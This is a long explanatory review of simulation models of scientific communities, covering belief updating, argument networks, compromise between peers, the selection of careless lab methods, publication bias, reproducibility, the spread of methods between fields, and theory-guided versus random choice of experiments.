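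A scientist in this model treats each choice she sees as evidence. If she thinks that her neighbours choose correctly 60% of the time, seeing one of them use A multiplies her odds on A by 1.5, and seeing one use B divides them by 1.5. Someone who has moved ten of these steps towards B must see at least ten more choices of A than of B before she switches. She also treats the same neighbour's choice as new evidence each time she looks. Two neighbours who both favour B can therefore make each other almost certain that B is better without anyone running an experiment.

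A fixed share of the scientists are experimenters. In each interaction, an experimenter observes the world with probability $\rho$ and a neighbour otherwise. Experiments always favour A and move her opinion by one step, as a neighbour's choice does. If $s$ of her four neighbours favour A, she moves towards A on average when

$$\rho+(1-\rho)\,\frac{2s-4}{4}>0.$$

If no neighbour agrees with her, she needs $\rho$ to be above 1/2. If one does, she needs it to be above 1/3, or more than one experiment for every two looks at a colleague.

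However, convincing the experimenters was not enough to convince everyone. When the two theories began with equal support and 10% or 25% of the scientists were experimenters, some scientists went on supporting B whatever the value of $\rho$. The whole community could come to support A only when half were experimenters. Support for B, the worse theory, survived in clusters of non-experimenters who reinforced one another's views. For example, a scientist on the straight edge of a block of B supporters has three neighbours who favour B and one who favours A, so she becomes steadily more certain of B.

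Martins then let scientists retire. Their replacements began with weak opinions and were more likely to favour whichever theory had more supporters at the time. A could now take over even when it started with only 1% support, if experimenters gave enough weight to their results. Below $\rho=1/3$ it never spread, and in several runs its few supporters abandoned it. Just above 1/3 the outcome varied a lot between runs, and at higher values the community settled on A. The newcomers mostly shared the majority's preference but were less certain of it, so a few observations were enough to change their minds. Martins compares this with the suggestion of Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, that new theories often win because their older opponents retire or die.

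In 2012 Martins replaced some of the links on the grid with links to randomly chosen scientists, which made agreement on A easier. Groups of B supporters still survived when experiments had too little influence.

These thresholds apply to experiments that never mislead, whereas experiments in Zollman's two-treatment model can mislead. Martins also speculates that we should expect better theories to win in physics and biology but not in the social sciences, where scholars rely more on authority. The simulation can't support that comparison without an estimate of how much weight each field gives evidence.

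### Theories as networks of arguments

Martins's scientists don't give reasons for their choices, but in the model Borg, Frey and colleagues (2018) present in *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry*, scientists exchange reasons. Each theory is a branching tree of arguments. Working on one argument leads to others further along the branch, and an argument in one theory may attack an argument in a rival theory. The model includes only these connections, not what the arguments are about.

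An argument counts as defended if, for every argument that attacks it, its theory contains one that attacks the attacker. An argument with no attackers is defended automatically. Agents compare theories by counting the defended arguments they know of, and they change theory when their own falls too far behind the best.

Suppose a scientist knows of three arguments for theory X and three for theory Y, and two of Y's arguments attack two of X's. X has one defended argument and Y has three, so she is inclined to switch to Y. A colleague then tells her about a fourth argument for X, which attacks both of the attackers. If no argument for Y attacks the new one, X now has four defended arguments and Y has one. Her earlier judgment of X was reasonable given what she knew, but she had not yet heard the reply to the objections.

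Each argument has six levels, and each level takes five rounds to investigate, so an argument takes 30 days if a round represents a working day. A scientist gradually discovers attacks and further arguments as she works. When she finds an attack on the argument she is studying, she looks for a reply among the arguments that branch off from it. If she sees none, she keeps investigating the attacked argument in the hope that it will lead to one.

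Scientists belong to collaborative groups, which pool everything their members know every five rounds. Each scientist may then also share recent findings about her current theory with people outside her group, much like publishing a paper. Borg and colleagues set the probability of this outside sharing at 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 1. A scientist who receives information can't do her own research in that round, because reading takes time.

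Borg and colleagues simulated communities of 10 to 100 scientists, with 100 runs for each setting. Communities with no sharing outside the group were the slowest and least successful. When each group worked on a single theory, communities that shared with probability 1 were faster than those that shared less often, and about as successful. When groups contained supporters of different theories, the amount of outside sharing made little difference as long as there was some, except that communities of 70 or 100 were faster with the most sharing.

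Even so, no setting showed the harm that Zollman found in dense networks of scientists testing two treatments. Differences in the role of information probably explain this. Zollman's scientists exchange results that can be wrong by chance, whereas an attack in the argument model is a real feature of the theories. An attack can mislead someone who doesn't know the reply, but further communication may supply it. Scientists in the argument model also respond to an attack by looking for an answer instead of simply lowering their opinion of the theory. And because working on an argument can reveal attacks on it, those who have moved to Y may discover that X has an answer to one of their objections, while Zollman's scientists learn nothing more about a treatment they have all abandoned.

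Borg and colleagues did not switch these features off one at a time, so their results don't show how much each contributes. Their measure of success was also more lenient than Zollman's, which requires everyone to agree. A run succeeded if no theory ended with more supporters than the best one, so an even split between the best theory and a rival counted as a success.

In *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry*, Borg, Frey and colleagues (2019) found that fully connected communities were still better at converging on the best theory than less connected ones. How the scientists judged theories also mattered. If 30 of one theory's 40 known arguments can be defended, and nine of another's ten, the first has more defended arguments but the second has a larger share. Judging by number favours a theory that many people have already explored. Diversity of theories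 was associated with success only under specific conditions, so the transient diversity that Zollman emphasised may matter less in this kind of inquiry.

Borg and colleagues describe their 2018 model as still too simple to tell us much about scientific practice. For example, a theory in the model can be challenged only by rival theories, not by experimental results that contradict it.

The researchers also simulated scientists who kept quiet about attacks on their own theory. This made success less likely in communities where each group worked on one theory and shared with others. It made little difference when groups contained supporters of different theories, perhaps because someone in the group had a reason to look for the missing objections.

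Exchanging reasons can also divide a community if its members can't remember them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Singer and colleagues (2019) in which agents with limited memories forget reasons that conflict with the view most of their earlier reasons support. An agent that remembers five reasons for a theory and three against it will forget one of the three to make room for a new one. An agent that starts with the opposite balance will forget a reason for the theory, and the two can end up far apart although both have heard every argument.

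### Should disagreeing scientists compromise?

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally well informed about a question and equally able to judge it. Suppose two astronomers who are peers estimate the distance to a galaxy at 40 and 60 million light years. Under a conciliatory norm, they should move towards each other's estimates, perhaps to 50 million, while under a steadfast norm each may keep her own. Justin, Šešelja and colleagues note that many philosophers consider conciliation rational for an individual, but that it is less clear whether it helps a community that is still investigating.

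Igor Douven tested the two norms in 2010 by adding random error to the evidence in Hegselmann and Krause's model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conciliatory communities found the truth faster than steadfast ones when the evidence was accurate. When the evidence was noisy, steadfast communities quickly got moderately close to the truth but then stopped improving, while conciliatory ones took longer but got closer.

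Hegselmann and Krause's equation shows how the weight on evidence affects this trade-off. The table gives the typical long-run error of one person's opinion as a percentage of the typical error in a single piece of evidence. It assumes 25 truth-seekers who are all in contact and whose evidence has independent random errors.

| Weight on new evidence | Error if each holds firm | Error if all average | Rounds to close 90% of the initial gap |
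|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 50% | 4 |
| 0.1 | 23% | 11% | 22 |

Averaging opinions reduces the error at both weights without slowing the group's average opinion as it approaches the truth. The delay comes from giving each new piece of evidence less weight. A community that does this gains more from averaging because its members' own errors have less effect in any one round, but the gain depends on those errors being independent.

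Compromise is also less useful when people disagree about what counts as good evidence. In a 2013 simulation by Rogier De Langhe, agents benefited from compromising with others who shared their standards for evidence, but not with those who used different ones.

The main danger of compromise is that it can end research on a better option. Neither simulation captures this, because agents in Hegselmann and Krause's model receive evidence whatever they believe. In Zollman's model, agents' beliefs determine what they test. If one doctor has a credence of 0.6 that a new treatment is better and another has 0.3, averaging their credences leaves both at 0.45. Neither will then test the treatment, even if it is better.

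The usual argument for stubborn scientists is that they help to divide scientific labour. *Let's not agree to disagree* (Santana, 2019) examines this claim. If it is right, science benefits from the stubbornness behind the physicist Max Planck's remark that science advances one funeral at a time. In Martins's model, though, the stubborn supporters of the old theory are an obstacle, because most of them only watch one another and so produce no new evidence. Stubbornness is more likely to help when the stubborn scientist is running experiments that nobody else would run.

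Most of these simulations don't separate what scientists believe from what they work on. *Scientific Disagreements* (Šešelja 2026) distinguishes norms about what to believe from norms about what to do to achieve the goals of science. But in Borg and colleagues' 2019 model, a scientist can become less confident in her theory and keep working on it. In one version, she had to wait the equivalent of ten weeks before changing theories. The two doctors could likewise both move to 0.45 and agree that one of them will continue the trial. The simulations give some support to compromise in belief, at least among people with similar standards and independent evidence. They give much less reason to abandon a line of research because a peer disagrees, especially if nobody else would continue it.

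## Copying research methods that publish well

Scientists learn methods from one another as well as beliefs. A doctoral student picks up her supervisor's sample sizes, statistical tests and standards of proof, and uses them when she starts her own laboratory. Laboratories also imitate successful rivals. To study how such habits spread, some modellers replace the single question or the landscape with a large set of hypotheses, some true and some false. The agents pass on methods of testing these hypotheses, and whether this makes a field more reliable depends on what kind of laboratory gets copied.

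### How many positive results are true

Suppose that 10% of the hypotheses a field tests are true, and that its studies support a true hypothesis 80% of the time (their power) and a false one 5% of the time (their false-positive rate). Out of 1,000 hypotheses, the 100 true ones produce 80 positive results and the 900 false ones produce 45. So 80 of the 125 positive results, or 64%, are true, and the other 36% are false discoveries. This share is much higher than the 5% false-positive rate because the field tests nine false hypotheses for every true one.

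If other laboratories repeat all 125 studies with the same error rates, they confirm 64 of the 80 true findings and only about two of the 45 false ones, so about 97% of the confirmed findings are true. Of the 59 or so that fail to replicate, 16 are true, or about 27%. A failed replication should lower confidence a lot, but it does not refute the hypothesis.

Each positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by the power divided by the false-positive rate, which here is 16. If only one hypothesis in 1,000 is true, less than 2% of first positive results are correct, and even after two successful replications a hypothesis has only about an 80% chance of being true. The reliability of published results therefore depends heavily on the share of tested hypotheses that are true and on the false-positive rate, both of which depend partly on how laboratories choose to work.

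### Laboratories that found other laboratories

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, asked what happens to error rates when scientific careers depend on publishing. They simulated 100 labs, each with a power $W$ and a level of effort $e$ between 1 and 100. These two numbers fix the lab's false-positive rate:

$$\alpha=\frac{W}{1+(1-W)e}.$$

A lab that declared every hypothesis true would detect all the true ones but also support all the false ones. Effort is the care that lets a lab keep its power high without supporting so many false hypotheses. Effort also takes time, so a lab with effort $e$ starts a new study in each time step with probability $1-0.2\log_{10}e$.

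In the basic version, labs test only new hypotheses, 10% of which are true, and journals publish every positive result and no negative ones. After each time step, the oldest of ten randomly chosen labs closes. Then, from another random ten, the lab with the greatest accumulated rewards starts a new lab, which inherits its founder's methods with small random changes. Labs that happen to publish more therefore start more new labs, even though none of them cheats or plans to cut corners.

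The table shows what the formulas imply for a lab with a power of 0.8.

| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 time steps | Share of papers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 8 | 64% |
| 10 | 27% | 26 | 25% |
| 1 | 67% | 68 | 12% |

Smaldino and McElreath started all labs with an effort of 75. When they kept power at 0.8 and let effort change from one generation to the next, effort fell and false discoveries rose. When they fixed effort and let power change, both power and the false-positive rate rose to 1, so every study supported its hypothesis. They consider the second result unrealistic because no lab could get away with confirming every hypothesis. The first is more plausible because journals and universities can check some aspects of power, such as sample size, but reviewers have trouble detecting false positives.

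The careless lab in the last row publishes more true findings than the careful one, about eight per 100 time steps compared with five. The harm comes from the 60 false papers it publishes in the same period, which readers can't tell apart from the true ones. The careless lab publishes more true findings because effort doesn't affect power in the model. A real lab that used smaller samples would usually miss more true effects. Smaldino and McElreath defend the assumption by arguing that researchers expect their hypotheses to be true and adapt their analysis until they find the effect, which keeps power high but produces more false positives.

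They also collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 1960 and 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this figure did not improve over the period, despite repeated appeals for larger samples. This is consistent with the model but can't confirm its mechanism, because large samples are expensive and power could have stayed low even if nobody had copied the methods of successful labs.

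### Paying labs to replicate

Replication might stop the decline, because careless labs produce more findings that fail to replicate. Smaldino and McElreath made their model very favourable to replication. Journals published every replication, whatever the result, and each earned half the reward of a new finding. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had earned by publishing it.

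At first, 1% of studies were replications, and labs could inherit a higher or lower rate. In the original simulation, the rate rose slowly to 8% while effort collapsed. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and found that a coding error had produced this slow rise. Labs inherited new replication rates, but the program kept using the initial 1%. In the corrected version, replications rose to nearly 100% of studies after about 730,000 time steps, then declined.

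Effort kept falling even while replication was spreading, because a quick replication earns as much credit as a thorough one. A lab with an effort of 75 gets a publishable result from only one new study in eight, whereas a replication always yields a paper, which earns half as much credit. Replicating therefore earns about four times as much credit per study. Once effort has dropped to about 3.6, more than half of new studies come out positive. New studies then earn more credit than replications, leaving aside the rewards and penalties that follow when other labs replicate them, and labs go back to doing new studies. The false-positive rate ended at 0.67, as the formula gives for a power of 0.8 and the lowest possible effort.

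Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusion about mavericks depended partly on mistakes in their program, but here the main conclusion still held after the error was corrected. Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary code review would have caught the error, and call for more simulations to be rebuilt independently.

Forcing labs to replicate did not prevent the decline either. When 25% or 50% of all studies had to be replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum. Smaldino and McElreath explained this with a simpler simulation in which labs never changed. Half the labs were careful, with an effort of 75, and half were careless, with an effort of 15 and a false-positive rate of 20%. With enough replication, the careful labs earned more on average, but the highest earners were careless labs that had not had a false finding exposed. Since the most successful lab in each sample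 founds the next one, careless methods spread even when they are worse on average.

The results don't seem to depend on the winner-takes-all rule for choosing parent labs. Kohrt and colleagues point out that later work, in which labs founded new labs in proportion to their rewards, gave qualitatively the same results. Smaldino and McElreath conclude that hiring and funding committees have to change what they reward, since stricter journal rules would leave researchers with the same reason to get around them.

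### Which negative results need publishing

Smaldino and McElreath assumed that labs can't publish new negative results. Their earlier paper, *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2015), used a model to examine how much this matters. In the model, researchers either test a new hypothesis or replicate a published one picked at random. Each hypothesis has a tally, the number of published positive results minus the number of published negative ones, and the model gives the probability that a hypothesis with a certain tally is true.

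More frequent replication hardly changed the probability that a hypothesis with a given tally was true, and mainly increased the number of hypotheses that reached a high tally. The share of true hypotheses and the false-positive rate had the most influence on this probability, and they affected replications as well as original studies. With few true hypotheses, a power of 0.6, a false-positive rate of 10% and many unpublished results, a hypothesis was more likely true than false only if its tally was five or more.

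McElreath and Smaldino found that journals could ignore negative results about new hypotheses with little or no harm, and sometimes with a benefit. The earlier example shows why. Of the 1,000 hypotheses, 875 fail their first test, and about 98% of these are false. Readers already know that 90% of new hypotheses are false, so they learn little from each failure. If journals published all 875, researchers who picked hypotheses to replicate at random would spend most of their time on these failures. A failed replication is much more informative because it lowers the probability that the finding is true from 64% to 27%. In the model, suppressing failed replications made the literature less reliable.

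Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modeled a series of tests of one claim. In their model, journals publish all positive results but only a fraction $\rho$ of negative ones. Readers update their beliefs by Bayes' theorem as though journals published everything, and research stops when belief in the claim passes an upper or a lower threshold. True claims almost always became accepted facts, but false claims often did too when $\rho$ was low.

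Suppose scientists test a false claim 1,000 times, with a power of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 5%, and get 50 positive and 950 negative results. If journals publish every positive result but only one negative result in ten, readers see 50 positive and 95 negative results. A reader who believes she is seeing every result would expect about seven positive results out of 145 if the claim were false and 87 if it were true. Fifty is far too many for a false claim, so she becomes practically certain that the claim is true, even though she has seen almost twice as many negative results as positive ones.

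Belief in a false claim moves in the right direction on average only if $\rho$ is greater than

$$\rho^*=\frac{\alpha\,\ln(W/\alpha)}{(1-\alpha)\,\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-W}},$$

which follows from setting the average change in the logarithm of the odds to zero. In this example, $\rho^*$ is about 15%. Just above that level, chance can still carry a false claim to acceptance, and Nissen and colleagues found that journals had to publish at least about 20% of negative results to make this unlikely. They cite an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the American drug regulator, in which 37 of 38 positive trials appeared as positive, while only 3 of 24 negative trials appeared as negative. Another five negative trials appeared as if they were positive.

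Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim may not help. When $\rho$, the share of negative results that journals publish, is too low, each new paper on a false claim raises belief in it on average, so a higher threshold only gives belief more time to drift toward acceptance. With a false-positive rate of 25%, raising the standard of evidence increased the number of false claims accepted unless $\rho$ was above about 30%.

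Researchers make the problem worse when they try several analyses and report only the one that gives a positive result, because this pushes the real false-positive rate above the 5% stated in the paper. If the real rate is 25% and the power is 0.8, journals would have to publish about 59% of negative results to keep belief in a false claim from rising on average. In this model, journals and authors can mislead a whole field without intending to, unlike Weatherall and colleagues' propagandist, who misled policy makers by choosing which studies to show them.

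Nissen and colleagues also criticise McElreath and Smaldino's use of the tally. A hypothesis with one negative result and one with three positive and four negative results both have a tally of −1. With a power of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 5%, the single negative result divides the odds that the hypothesis is true by about 2.4, whereas the seven results together multiply them by about 54. Hiding some results can improve the judgment of readers who use only the tally, but on average it can't help readers who would otherwise know all the results and could read them without effort.

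The criticism weakens the argument for leaving new negative results unpublished. But time and attention are limited, and McElreath and Smaldino's point about where replication effort goes would still hold if researchers chose what to replicate at random. They acknowledge that their model leaves out the time researchers may waste repeating the same failed study when they can't see one another's negative results. Posting such results online without formal publication would avoid much of that waste.

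Both models support publishing negative results about claims that people already believe. Nissen and colleagues let the chance of publishing a negative result rise with belief in the claim, up to certainty for a claim that everyone accepts, and far fewer false claims became established. This assumption is plausible because editors like surprising results. In ecology, early papers all reported strong links between an animal's bodily symmetry and its mating success, and a growing number of later papers found no link. Nissen and colleagues limit their conclusions to modest claims that a field settles with a dozen or two studies, and exclude much more heavily researched questions, such as whether smoking causes cancer.

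### Reproducible but false

Even if everyone worked carefully and published everything, successful replication would not guarantee truth. Suppose a coin lands heads half the time, but researchers consider only two theories, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 90% of the time. In a hundred tosses, the 60% theory fits better unless at least 78 come up heads, which practically never happens. Replications will therefore consistently favour the 60% theory, correctly showing that it is the better of the two, even though it is false and nobody has tested the right theory.

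In *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, Devezer, Nardin and colleagues (2019) simulate a community whose research habits can lead to this kind of error. The scientists try to find which of 14 candidate statistical models, each combining up to three factors, generates the data. One model is the consensus at any time. In each step, a randomly chosen scientist proposes a rival and compares the two on new data, using a standard criterion that rewards good fit and penalises complexity. The winner immediately becomes the consensus.

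The scientists differ in how they choose the rival model. Theory testers add a single factor to the consensus or remove one, and removing a factor also removes any combination that includes it. Boundary testers keep everything in the consensus and add interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Mavericks ignore the consensus and propose one of the 14 models at random, whereas Weisberg and Muldoon's mavericks avoided approaches that others had tried. Replicators repeat the previous comparison with new data, and the result counts as reproduced if the same model wins.

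Communities made up almost entirely of boundary testers had nearly perfect reproducibility because they kept comparing false models that were very different from one another, so the same false model won each time. They took about 1,590 steps on average to first reach the true model, and spent little time on it. Mavericks found the true model quickly and kept it as the consensus for much longer, but their results were less reproducible, partly because they often compared similar models, where either could win by chance. Across all the simulations, the reproducibility of a community's results had practically no correlation with how long it held the true model.

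Once the true model became the consensus, it usually stayed the consensus, and results were more reproducible during that time than at others. Reproducibility is therefore some evidence of truth, but reproducibility also depends on which alternatives scientists have tried. Scientists in a field with a high replication rate could still be comparing the wrong theories.

Devezer and colleagues also simulated communities with equal numbers of every type. These mixed communities did better than the worst uniform ones on every measure, including speed, time spent on the true model and reproducibility, and their results varied less from run to run. Sometimes a uniform community did better. In a version without replicators and with little noise, using the Schwarz criterion to compare models, a mixed community held the true model 62% of the time, compared with 72% for mavericks alone, 67% for theory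 testers and 48% for boundary testers. Mixing strategies protects a community that doesn't know which one suits its problem, though it does less well than choosing the best strategy from the start.

The poor performance of boundary testers depends on how strictly they follow their strategy and on how noisy the data are. In the simulations that took 1,590 steps, they never departed from their strategy. When every scientist had a small chance of proposing any model, and noise was low, all communities without replicators found the truth in about three to six steps on average. When the random variation in the data was four times as large as the signal, boundary testers did better than the others.

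Devezer and colleagues say the model's main limitation is that its scientists have no memory. One lost comparison is enough to overturn a consensus, no matter how many it has won. Scientists who remembered past results could search more systematically, so the model may exaggerate the need for mavericks. It also leaves out careers and incentives, though Devezer and colleagues note that if universities rewarded only reproducibility, strategies like boundary testing might spread for the same reason that careless methods do in Smaldino and McElreath's model.

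### When careful work also publishes more

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, effort only slows a lab down and reduces the number of positive results it gets. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, gave labs a reason to make an effort. A lab that works harder on theory, or reads more widely, picks better hypotheses to test. The probability that its hypothesis is true is

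$$P(T)=\frac{b_0+b_1(e-1)}{e},$$

which rises from $b_0$ at the lowest effort towards $b_1$ as effort increases. They also changed the formula for false positives so that a diligent lab can always keep them low, even if its techniques are as powerful as possible. In the original formula, a lab with a power of 1 has a false-positive rate of 1 whatever its effort.

Stewart and Plotkin compared fields in which 1% of available hypotheses were true, fields in which 25% were, and fields in which labs could raise the figure from 1% towards 25% by making more effort. Effort collapsed in the first two. In the third it rose, and the false-positive rate stayed close to the lowest technically possible, so these labs did better science than labs that had good hypotheses available without extra effort.

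The table shows why, using Stewart and Plotkin's formulas. It gives the number of papers a lab publishes in 100 time steps if the lab detects every true hypothesis, can reduce false positives to 4% at best, and loses as much time to careful work as labs do in Smaldino and McElreath's model.

| Effort | 1% of hypotheses true | 25% true | Effort raises the share from 1% towards 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
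| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 8 | 29 | 19 |
| 7 | 5 | 24 | 21 |
| 50 | 3 | 19 | 18 |

In the middle columns, a lab with an effort of 7 publishes more if it cuts its effort a little. In the last column, the same cut makes it publish less, because it picks worse hypotheses but still tests them carefully enough to reject most of the false ones. Selection therefore keeps effort near 7 in that column.

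However, a lab that makes no effort and declares every hypothesis true publishes about five times as much as the careful lab. Careful work survives in the model because methods change in small steps, and labs whose effort falls just below 7 do worse. If a lab abandoned its standards all at once, perhaps by adopting a new technique that makes almost any result look positive, many others would copy it. Stewart and Plotkin accept that the careless outcome is always possible, and found that a field that starts close enough to it will end up there.

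The careful outcome requires methods that can keep false positives low and theories that can tell good hypotheses from bad. When the share of hypotheses that are true ranges from 1% to 25%, the lowest achievable false-positive rate must be no more than about 8%. If theory can raise that share to 50%, the limit rises above 10%. Replication alone did not prevent the decline, as Smaldino and McElreath also found, but it made the careful outcome easier to reach when labs could also improve their hypotheses. In one case, effort collapsed without replication and rose when 10% of studies were replications.

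Stewart and Plotkin's result gives scientists reason to value theory, provided that the theory helps predict which hypotheses are true. A theory that only restates its own assumptions takes effort and brings no benefit. The model also uses one number for two kinds of effort, so a lab that thinks harder about its hypotheses also tests them more carefully. If labs could choose the two separately, some might pick good hypotheses but test them carelessly, much like the labs in the 25% column.

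### Reviewers and methods from other fields

Poor methods may also persist because the people who judge research use them too. In 2006 two sports scientists introduced magnitude-based inference, a statistical method that compares the chance that a treatment helps an athlete with the risk that it harms them. They distributed it as a spreadsheet, so researchers could use it without understanding the calculations. The method often produced false positives, which made small studies easier to publish. Sports scientists used it in hundreds of papers despite years of criticism from statisticians.

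Smaldino and O'Connor (2022), in *Interdisciplinarity Can Aid the Spread of Better Methods Between Scientific Communities*, used this case to motivate a model of a field with two methods. Work done with the ordinary method is worth 1, and work done with the better one is worth $1+\delta$. Reviewers give part of their credit for quality, which they can judge only with competence $\omega$, and a share $s$ for using the same method as they do. Researchers tend to copy colleagues who receive more credit. If a proportion $p$ of them already use the better method, it spreads when

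$$\delta>\frac{s(1-2p)}{(1-s)\,\omega}.$$

Suppose that $s$ and $\omega$ are both 0.5. If almost nobody uses the better method, it can spread only if $\delta$ is greater than 2, which means its results are worth more than three times as much as those of the ordinary method. Once a quarter of the field uses it, results worth just over twice as much are enough. A good method can therefore fail because too few people use it at the start, even though no reviewer wants bad research.

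Smaldino and O'Connor then connected the field to another in which the better method was already common. Some reviews came from the other field, and researchers sometimes copied the method of someone there. A moderate amount of either was often enough for the better method to take over, and the two reinforced each other. Copying had the stronger effect because it can bring in the better method directly, while outside reviewers only change part of the credit a paper receives. The other field only had to have adopted the better method already, even by accident, and did not have to be more competent or less biased.

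Contact can also spread worse methods, though this was rare in the simulations. It happened when reviewers in the second field could not judge quality and gave all methods equal credit, while reviewers in the first field rewarded only their own inferior method. Researchers who used the inferior method then received more credit overall, and that method took over in both fields. A little competence in the second field, or some bias towards its own methods, usually prevented this.

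A method that lets researchers publish faster poses a greater threat. Smaldino and O'Connor did not simulate this case, but they explain that contact between fields will spread the faster method instead of the better one if the extra papers bring more credit than the better method's quality does. In their model, the faster method would then also produce more knowledge in total, because every paper has some positive value. That assumption can fail, as with the careless labs in Smaldino and McElreath's model, which publish mostly false results that may be worse than nothing. Contact between fields is therefore more likely to help when reviewers can recognise quality than when universities count papers.

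Reviewers can also judge only the methods they see. A researcher who tries ten analyses and reports one usually doesn't say so, and outside reviewers can't detect this from the finished paper any better than colleagues can. In sports science, researchers reported the method openly, which let statisticians criticise it. When its inventors submitted a defence of the method to a leading journal, statisticians reviewed the paper and rejected it. The journal later banned the method.

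Smaldino and O'Connor don't recommend merging fields altogether, because a new method can become established in one field and then spread to others. In a single large community, the method's few early users would have to persuade biased reviewers.

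## Choosing experiments in order to build theories

The scientists in the models so far choose from a list that the modeller wrote, such as two treatments, the points on a landscape, or Devezer and colleagues' 14 statistical models, and the list always includes the best answer. Real scientists often have to construct a theory before they can test it. *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, by Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, simulates agents who collect observations, build theories to account for them and learn from one another. It was posted as a preprint in 2022, and the journal *Collective Intelligence* published a revised version in February 2026.

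Dubova and colleagues wanted to know which experiment a scientist should do next. Karl Popper advised scientists to look for the experiments most likely to prove their theories false. Imre Lakatos stressed crucial experiments, which decide between two rival theories. Thomas Kuhn observed that most scientists run experiments whose results they already broadly expect. All three views assume that a theory should guide the choice. Dubova and colleagues compared such strategies with choosing experiments at random.

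### Theories as summaries

The ground truth in this model is a cloud of possible observations. Dubova and colleagues give the example of an alien species whose members differ in height, weight, brain size and score on a memory test. Each observation is one alien, and each property is a dimension. The simulated worlds have 20 or 100 dimensions, and their observations fall into 2, 10 or 30 clusters. Each cluster is a Gaussian distribution, densest at its centre. Within a cluster, some properties rise and fall together, but a pattern in one cluster may not hold in another.

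The agents' theories are autoencoders, small neural networks that reduce an observation to a few numbers and then use those numbers to rebuild the whole observation approximately. Each theory has three or six hidden units, which produce these numbers. Training reduces the difference between the original observation and the rebuilt one, known as the reconstruction error.

Summaries of this kind work only where the measurements follow a pattern. Suppose an alien's weight in kilograms is usually its height in centimetres minus 100. A network with one hidden unit can store a single number for each alien and recover both measurements. For an alien who is 170 cm tall and weighs 80 kg, the nearest point that fits the pattern is 175 cm and 75 kg, so the network is wrong by 5 on each. A theory in this sense describes many facts with a few quantities. A network with three hidden units can't describe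 all 30 clusters well, so its theory is a compromise.

### Seven ways to choose

An agent runs an experiment by fixing the value of one dimension, for example by looking for an alien of a certain height. The program then draws the other properties from the ground truth. In some simulations the agent records all of them, and in others only half. Groups of five or ten agents collect 300 observations between them.

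Agents who use a theory to choose an experiment start from an observation that someone has already made and look for a nearby one. Confirmation-seekers start from an observation that their theory explains well, and falsifiers from one that it explains badly. Agents guided by disagreement start where their own theory and a colleague's make very different predictions. One hybrid strategy combines disagreement with confirmation, and another combines it with falsification. Novelty-seekers look for observations as unlike their earlier ones as possible, and the remaining agents choose at random. Everyone except the random choosers begins with ten random observations and later makes one choice in ten at random.

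Dubova and colleagues measured perceived and actual success by reconstruction error. Perceived error is the error on the data the agents collected, and actual error is the error on a representative sample of the whole ground truth. The preprint called these "subjective" and "objective". They used regression across 9,060 simulations to separate the effect of each strategy from the effects of group size, the complexity of the world and the other settings. The table gives each strategy's average error relative to random choice, so a negative number means a smaller error than random choice.

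| How agents choose experiments | Perceived error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | −433 | +1,228 |
| Disagreement and confirmation | −431 | +720 |
| Disagreement | −405 | +667 |
| Disagreement and falsification | −282 | +582 |
| Falsification | −276 | +657 |
| Novelty | +158 | +262 |
| Random | 0 | 0 |

Confirmation-seekers had the lowest perceived error and the highest actual error. Compared with random choice, every strategy guided by a theory made the agents' theories look better but made them worse. Reconstruction error has no natural unit, so the signs and order of the numbers matter more than their sizes.

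The advantage of random choice held in simple and complex worlds, in small and large groups, and when Dubova and colleagues looked at the best theory in each group instead of the average one. It also held at every point from 50 to 300 observations, although novelty-seeking was about as good in some analyses. Dubova later wrote that all three authors had expected falsification and crucial experiments to produce the better theories.

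They ran further simulations to look for conditions that might favour other strategies. Novelty-seeking seemed likely to help at the start, when an agent knows almost nothing and a varied sample should teach it the most. They let novelty-seekers start after a single random observation and measured every group after every five new observations. At first, novelty-seeking and random choice did equally well. By 60 observations, the random choosers had better theories on average, and their lead kept growing.

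Another possibility was that choosing experiments by theory works badly only when the theory is poor. Dubova and colleagues therefore trained each agent on 10, 50 or 100 random observations before the experiments began. With 100 each, a group of ten started with 1,000 observations in total, more than three times as many as it went on to collect. The ranking of the strategies did not change, and agents who then started choosing experiments by theory fell further and further behind those who continued at random.

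### Why narrow data mislead

Agents guided by a theory collected less varied data than agents who chose experiments at random, and their data became less varied as they learned. This can produce a theory that fits the data they collected but is inaccurate for the whole population. Suppose, for example, that a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in younger patients and by 30 in older ones, that half of all patients are older, and that a theory must predict the same reduction for everyone. A researcher who samples patients at random will predict 20. She is wrong by 10 points for every patient, so her average squared error is 100, both on her own data and in the whole population.

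A second researcher begins with younger patients and looks for cases that fit. If she chose only younger patients, her theory would be 10, with no error on her own data and an average squared error of 200 in the population. If, like the agents in the simulations, she instead makes one choice in ten at random, about 5% of her patients are older and her theory moves to 11. Her perceived error, on her own data, is 19, compared with 100 for the first researcher, but her actual error in the population is 181. Testing thousands more patients in the same way would not change these numbers.

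The example doesn't explain why falsifiers did badly, because a falsifier would end up near the right compromise in it. She would test the older patients, whom her theory fits worst, until her estimate passed 20 and the younger patients became the worse fit. But in a world with 30 clusters, the agents have not seen most of the space, and these falsifiers search only near failures they already know about. They can keep testing one region that their theory fits badly while it is also wrong in places where nobody has looked.

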